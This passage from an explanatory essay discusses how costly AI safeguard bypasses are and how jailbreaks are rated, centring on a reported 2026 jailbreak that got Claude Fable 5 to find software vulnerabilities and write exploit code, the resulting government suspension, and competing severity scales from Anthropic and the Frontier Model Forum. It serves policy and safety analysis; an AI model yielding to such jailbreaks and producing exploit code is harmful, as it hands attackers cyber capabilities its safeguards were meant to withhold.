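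Even so, the result weakens the assumption that bypasses will stay costly. Once someone has built such a tool, attacking a retrained classifier may only require running the tool again, without a new discovery by an expert. The UK AI Security Institute thinks better classifiers alone may be a poor defence, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. If it is right, the cost of a bypass will increasingly depend on account monitoring and bans, and outsiders know little about how strong these are.

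How long a bypass has to stay costly depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak makes every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the yearly risk took about three months to exceed the developer's threshold, because attackers needed time to complete their projects. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month. It also keeps its red team searching for jailbreaks after release and retrains its models on new ones every 24 hours.

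Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in 18 days, so a month is a realistic target for some repairs. But the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack. If it did, the risk would cross the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would also be much too slow for an attack that needs only a few days of help.

### Are safeguards useless if someone can always bypass them?

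Safeguards that someone can always bypass can still be useful, because a bypass may be too slow or difficult for many of the people who want one. The UK institute's record of jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that safeguards are pointless, though some people draw that conclusion from it. In the invented case above, attackers could get past the safeguards by spending another 60 days, but most gave up, so the safeguards cut the expected damage from $300 million to $100 million a year.

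Nasr and colleagues broke almost every defence they tested, and combining several filters didn't stop their attacks. They still recommend filters as a useful but limited part of a wider defence, because filters block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Such attackers may well be the majority of people who misuse a model, even if they aren't the most dangerous.

The pessimists are right in some circumstances. Refusal training does little to hinder an attacker who has downloaded a model and can remove the training with little money or effort. A safeguard on a hosted model is nearly worthless against a particular harm if a free universal jailbreak is circulating and the company hasn't fixed it. But a bypass takes almost no money or effort in either case, so these examples don't show that a safeguard is equally weak when bypassing it takes a lot of either.

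A better objection is that safeguards may persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept private. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that concentrating on protection mechanisms could create false confidence in a system as a whole. In the invented case, the developer might focus on the $200 million of damage its safeguards prevent each year and overlook the further $80 million that withholding the model would have prevented. The safeguards are still useful, since releasing the model without them would be worse. But the developer has to weigh the extra $80 million of expected damage against the benefits of release, and consider whether it could get most of those benefits by giving only vetted users access to the dangerous abilities.

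## How one jailbreak is judged: the Claude Fable 5 case and severity scores

In June 2026, the US government decided that one reported jailbreak justified restricting Claude Fable 5, a model already on sale. Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it was dangerous. The two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Two proposals followed, a draft from Anthropic in July and a first version from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in November.

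### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

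| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon takes its researchers' findings to US officials |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the government's order and suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
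| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The 11 June date comes from Axios and the rest from Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reports that the controls were lifted late on 30 June and that Fable was due back the next day. Accounts that seem to differ by a day therefore refer to different events, the lifting of the controls and Fable's return. The suspension lasted 19 days, though press reports put it at two or three weeks.

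The order was an export control that barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic says the government cited "national security authorities" but doesn't name a statute. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

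An export control is an odd tool for this problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for a criminal who is a US citizen, and the order as written would have left that person with access.

CyberScoop reports that Anthropic reached an agreement with the Commerce Department to redeploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first, and Bove reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access. The government apparently trusted limiting access to approved users more than it trusted Fable's filters.

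Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

### A dispute about harm

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government said little in public about why this was serious. Bove reports that the government feared hostile actors could bypass the guardrails, and Anthropic says that by 12 June it had received only verbal evidence from officials.

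Anthropic's side is much better documented. On 12 June, Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After more testing, it reported on 30 June that three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. It said all eight of the other models it named could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

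Anthropic and the government didn't dispute that a bypass existed, and they weren't really arguing about how much effort it took. Neither said how long the jailbreak had taken to find, and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls it trivial. Anthropic had never claimed that every jailbreak would be hard to find. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and the others narrow, and an easy, narrow jailbreak is consistent with that.

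They disagreed about how much harm the jailbreak enabled and how much harm should justify withdrawing a product. Anthropic argued that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so applying this standard to all of them would essentially stop new releases. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and the response disproportionate, though it admits it knows very little about the specifics.

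Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak technique. A jailbreak demonstrated on easy vulnerabilities might also work on difficult ones that only Fable's underlying model can find, and running weaker models on the easy ones wouldn't reveal this. A better test would apply the technique to software with flaws that weaker models are known to miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

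Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. It rates a jailbreak as minor if it only gets answers to requests within the margin, narrow and harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic rated all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor.

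Most of Amazon's report fits there. In a fuller account of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic lists finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other tools can already find them, but lists developing exploits as high-risk. The classifiers are supposed to block high-risk work until the company has better ways to identify legitimate users. The exploit code therefore looks like a failure of the safeguard, even if it was a simple example. Anthropic's reply that any model could have written the code shows that the failure probably had little effect, but not that the safeguard worked.

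In a separate case, SecurityWeek reports, Anthropic did reject a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable. The company said a true jailbreak has to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. By that definition, Amazon's finding wouldn't count as a jailbreak, even a minor one.

### Anthropic's draft scale

People who deal with software flaws have long rated them on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks, which it said it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had published a fuller draft by 3 July. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks and has four scores.

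| Score | Low if | High if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, already do as much | The answers are at expert level or greatly speed up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Using it takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
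| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The evaluator adds the scores to get one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

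If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum score, which evaluators may raise. They might do so because the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the company has no quick way to block the technique, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with others.

The first and third scores are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at handling language models. A jailbreak that only a patient specialist could operate, but that produced work a professional hacker would value, would score high for gain and low for ease. Unreliable answers reduce the gain because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones, so a jailbreak that makes the model noticeably worse should get a lower rating.

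The last row of the table is ambiguous. A simple technique that only one trusted researcher knows is easy to find but also secret, so it could get either a high or a low score.

#### One vulnerability at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would assign a serious level because the attacker would have gained something new. If a jailbreak got a model to find the same flaw today, the level would be CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

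The same reasoning would give Amazon's jailbreak CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparisons are right and complete. If the technique would also have worked on vulnerabilities that other models miss, the gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count. A technique as simple as Techzine describes would then score as severe on at least two of them, ease and discoverability. The rating could therefore be CJS-0 or well above it, depending on a test that Anthropic hasn't described. With the scale, the two sides would have had a specific question to settle, which they apparently lacked in June.

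Agreeing on a severity rating wouldn't have settled whether to suspend the model. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds to a jailbreak, and the draft doesn't propose a level at which a government should withdraw a product. The decision to withdraw one would also depend on what users would lose and whether the company could fix the problem while the model was still running.

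### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Kumari reported in *Explained* on 9 November 2026 that the Forum had released version 1.0 of a framework for rating cyber jailbreaks, with comments open until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

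The Forum uses almost the same four factors as Anthropic and scores each from 0 to 3. The first two make up severity and the last two make up likelihood.

| Factor | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, without redesign |
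| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can set off an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Heavy spending on tokens, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Adding severity and likelihood gives a final rating from low to critical. The company should still deal with a jailbreak that has a gain of zero, but through its ordinary policies and existing security ratings. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little if illegal services already sell such attacks, but it would score higher if the model made the attack better than anything on sale.

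Tom's Hardware describes capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. Taken literally, this would make all four scores equal, so the Forum presumably means something looser, such as a limit on how far the final rating can move from the capability gain score.

The two ends of the gain score also seem to use different baselines. A zero is based on a comparison with tools anyone can get, and a 3 on a comparison with the same model without safeguards. A fully jailbroken model that is only slightly better than a free tool would therefore show a small gain by the first comparison but score a 3 by the second. Anthropic's draft avoids this by reserving its top score for help that matters to experts. That standard is harder to apply consistently, because evaluators have to judge what an expert would find useful.

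### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose a jailbreak is circulating free on social media. It takes one message and works on questions about any kind of hacking, but the answers contain only what is already in textbooks. A skilled team spent four months and $200,000 finding a second jailbreak and has told nobody about it. Each use needs an expert, but this jailbreak unlocks everything the model can do, from finding new vulnerabilities to writing malicious software. Assume no other tool comes close to matching it. Reasonable scores on the Forum's factors would be as follows.

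| | Free jailbreak, public information | Costly jailbreak, whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 9 | 6 |

Simply adding the scores would rank the harmless jailbreak as more severe than the one that defeats every safeguard. Both frameworks prevent this by treating a gain of zero as decisive, whatever the other scores are. Anthropic's evaluators would stop at CJS-0, and the Forum would leave the case to ordinary procedures.

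The costly jailbreak is harder to rate. On Anthropic's scale it would score at or near the top for gain and breadth but very low for ease and discoverability, which suggests a level near the middle. Evaluators could then raise that level, for instance if the company had no quick repair. If a team member later posted the method online, its discoverability score would go from the lowest to the highest in a day. A company that had planned its response around the first rating would be unprepared, so it would make sense to start the repair as if the method were already public.

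Testers' costs affect these ratings only through the two likelihood scores. A jailbreak that cost $14,200 in tokens to find and one that cost $1 million might both score zero for ease of discovery, although the difference matters a great deal to a novice. Neither framework replaces reporting the hours and dollars spent.

A rule about zero also doesn't help when the gain is small. Suppose the free jailbreak improves slightly on existing tools, for a gain of 1. Its plain sum is 10, compared with 6 for the costly one. If the Forum's ceiling meant that no other score could exceed the gain, the free jailbreak's sum would fall to 4 and it would rank below the costly one. The ranking therefore depends on how the ceiling works.

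### What adding the scores assumes

Which of those two jailbreaks should rank higher depends partly on the number of attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose 10,000 people use the free one and each causes an average of $100 in extra damage, for a total of $1 million. The team with the costly jailbreak has a 5% chance of carrying out a $100 million attack, for an expected loss of $5 million, so the costly jailbreak is worse. If 100,000 people used the free one, the total would be $10 million and it would be worse. The scores leave out both factors, so they would be the same in either case.

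Adding can be justified under one condition. Suppose expected harm is the product of four quantities, one for each factor:

$$H = g\,b\,e\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log H = \log g + \log b + \log e + \log d .$$

If each score is the logarithm of its quantity, adding the scores is the same as multiplying the quantities. Anthropic seems to have this in mind, since it calls its scale logarithmic in spirit. A gain of zero needs its own rule because the formula gives zero harm whenever $g$ is zero, but adding a score of zero leaves the total of the other scores unchanged.

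Adding the scores only works, though, if a point multiplies the harm by the same amount on every factor. If one more point for gain makes a jailbreak ten times as harmful, while one more for discoverability only doubles the harm, the two points shouldn't count equally. Anthropic gives no data on this. The factors also interact. A jailbreak that only experts can operate will attract fewer users, but those users may be most able to do damage with it.

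Software security has had the same problem with CVSS, which measures how severe a flaw is but gives little indication of whether anyone will exploit it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two other systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization uses a series of questions to help an organisation decide what to do, such as patch immediately or wait.

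A prediction system for jailbreaks would need records of which ones people use and what they use them for. The AI companies hold most of those records. Until they share them, a severity score is best used to decide which of several reports to look at first, not to estimate expected harm.

### Who does the grading

Anthropic wrote its draft and would apply it to jailbreaks of its own models. As with its bounties, it has an incentive to grade low, and a high score might also lead to another suspension. Evaluators can raise a total but never lower it, which offers some protection. But the company also chooses the four scores that go into the total, and if it scores the gain as zero, the process ends without using the other three.

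The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic's main defence in June was that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and within weeks it proposed a scale that gives such jailbreaks the lowest rating. Techzine describes the proposal as a bid to write a rulebook for the whole industry. But anyone measuring the harm from a jailbreak would have to ask what it adds to existing tools, so the test is reasonable, though someone other than the developer should carry it out.

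FAR.AI's experience suggests that disagreements over severity are common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A shared scale would help only if both sides published the score for each factor with the evidence behind it. An outsider could then challenge a particular score, for example by showing that none of the comparison models can do the task.

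No single company writes the rules in the Forum's version, but the Forum's members are still the developers whose models would be rated. Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar, though it has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. Government testing bodies could provide more independent scores, but they would also need to publish their own findings. In the Fable case, the main public account of the US testers' conclusions came from Anthropic.

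### A baseline that moves

Both frameworks measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak compared with the tools available at the time. This is the right comparison for deciding how to respond to one jailbreak today, since blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm, but it tracks danger over time poorly. When only one model can find a type of vulnerability, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability scores high. Once ten models can find it, the same jailbreak scores zero, even though far more people can now carry out the attack.

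The comparison can also become circular. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. A jailbreak of either model scores zero because an attacker could use the other instead. Fixing both would take the ability away from attackers, but the scores give neither company a reason to go first. Every company is then held only to the standard of the worst-defended model on the market.

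One solution is to compare a jailbroken model only with tools that work without a jailbreak. Anthropic's defence in June met this test, because the company said the other models had found Amazon's vulnerabilities without any bypass. Its written draft is less strict and refers only to widely available tools, including weaker models. The Forum's framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it, is less strict still and includes models with fewer safeguards among the attacker's alternatives.

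The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of a baseline an open question and suggested that companies might agree on common practices. Evaluators could start by recording the date and the comparison tools beside every score. They could also give a second score against a baseline that stays fixed for several years, so that repeated scores of zero couldn't hide a steady rise in what jailbroken models can do.
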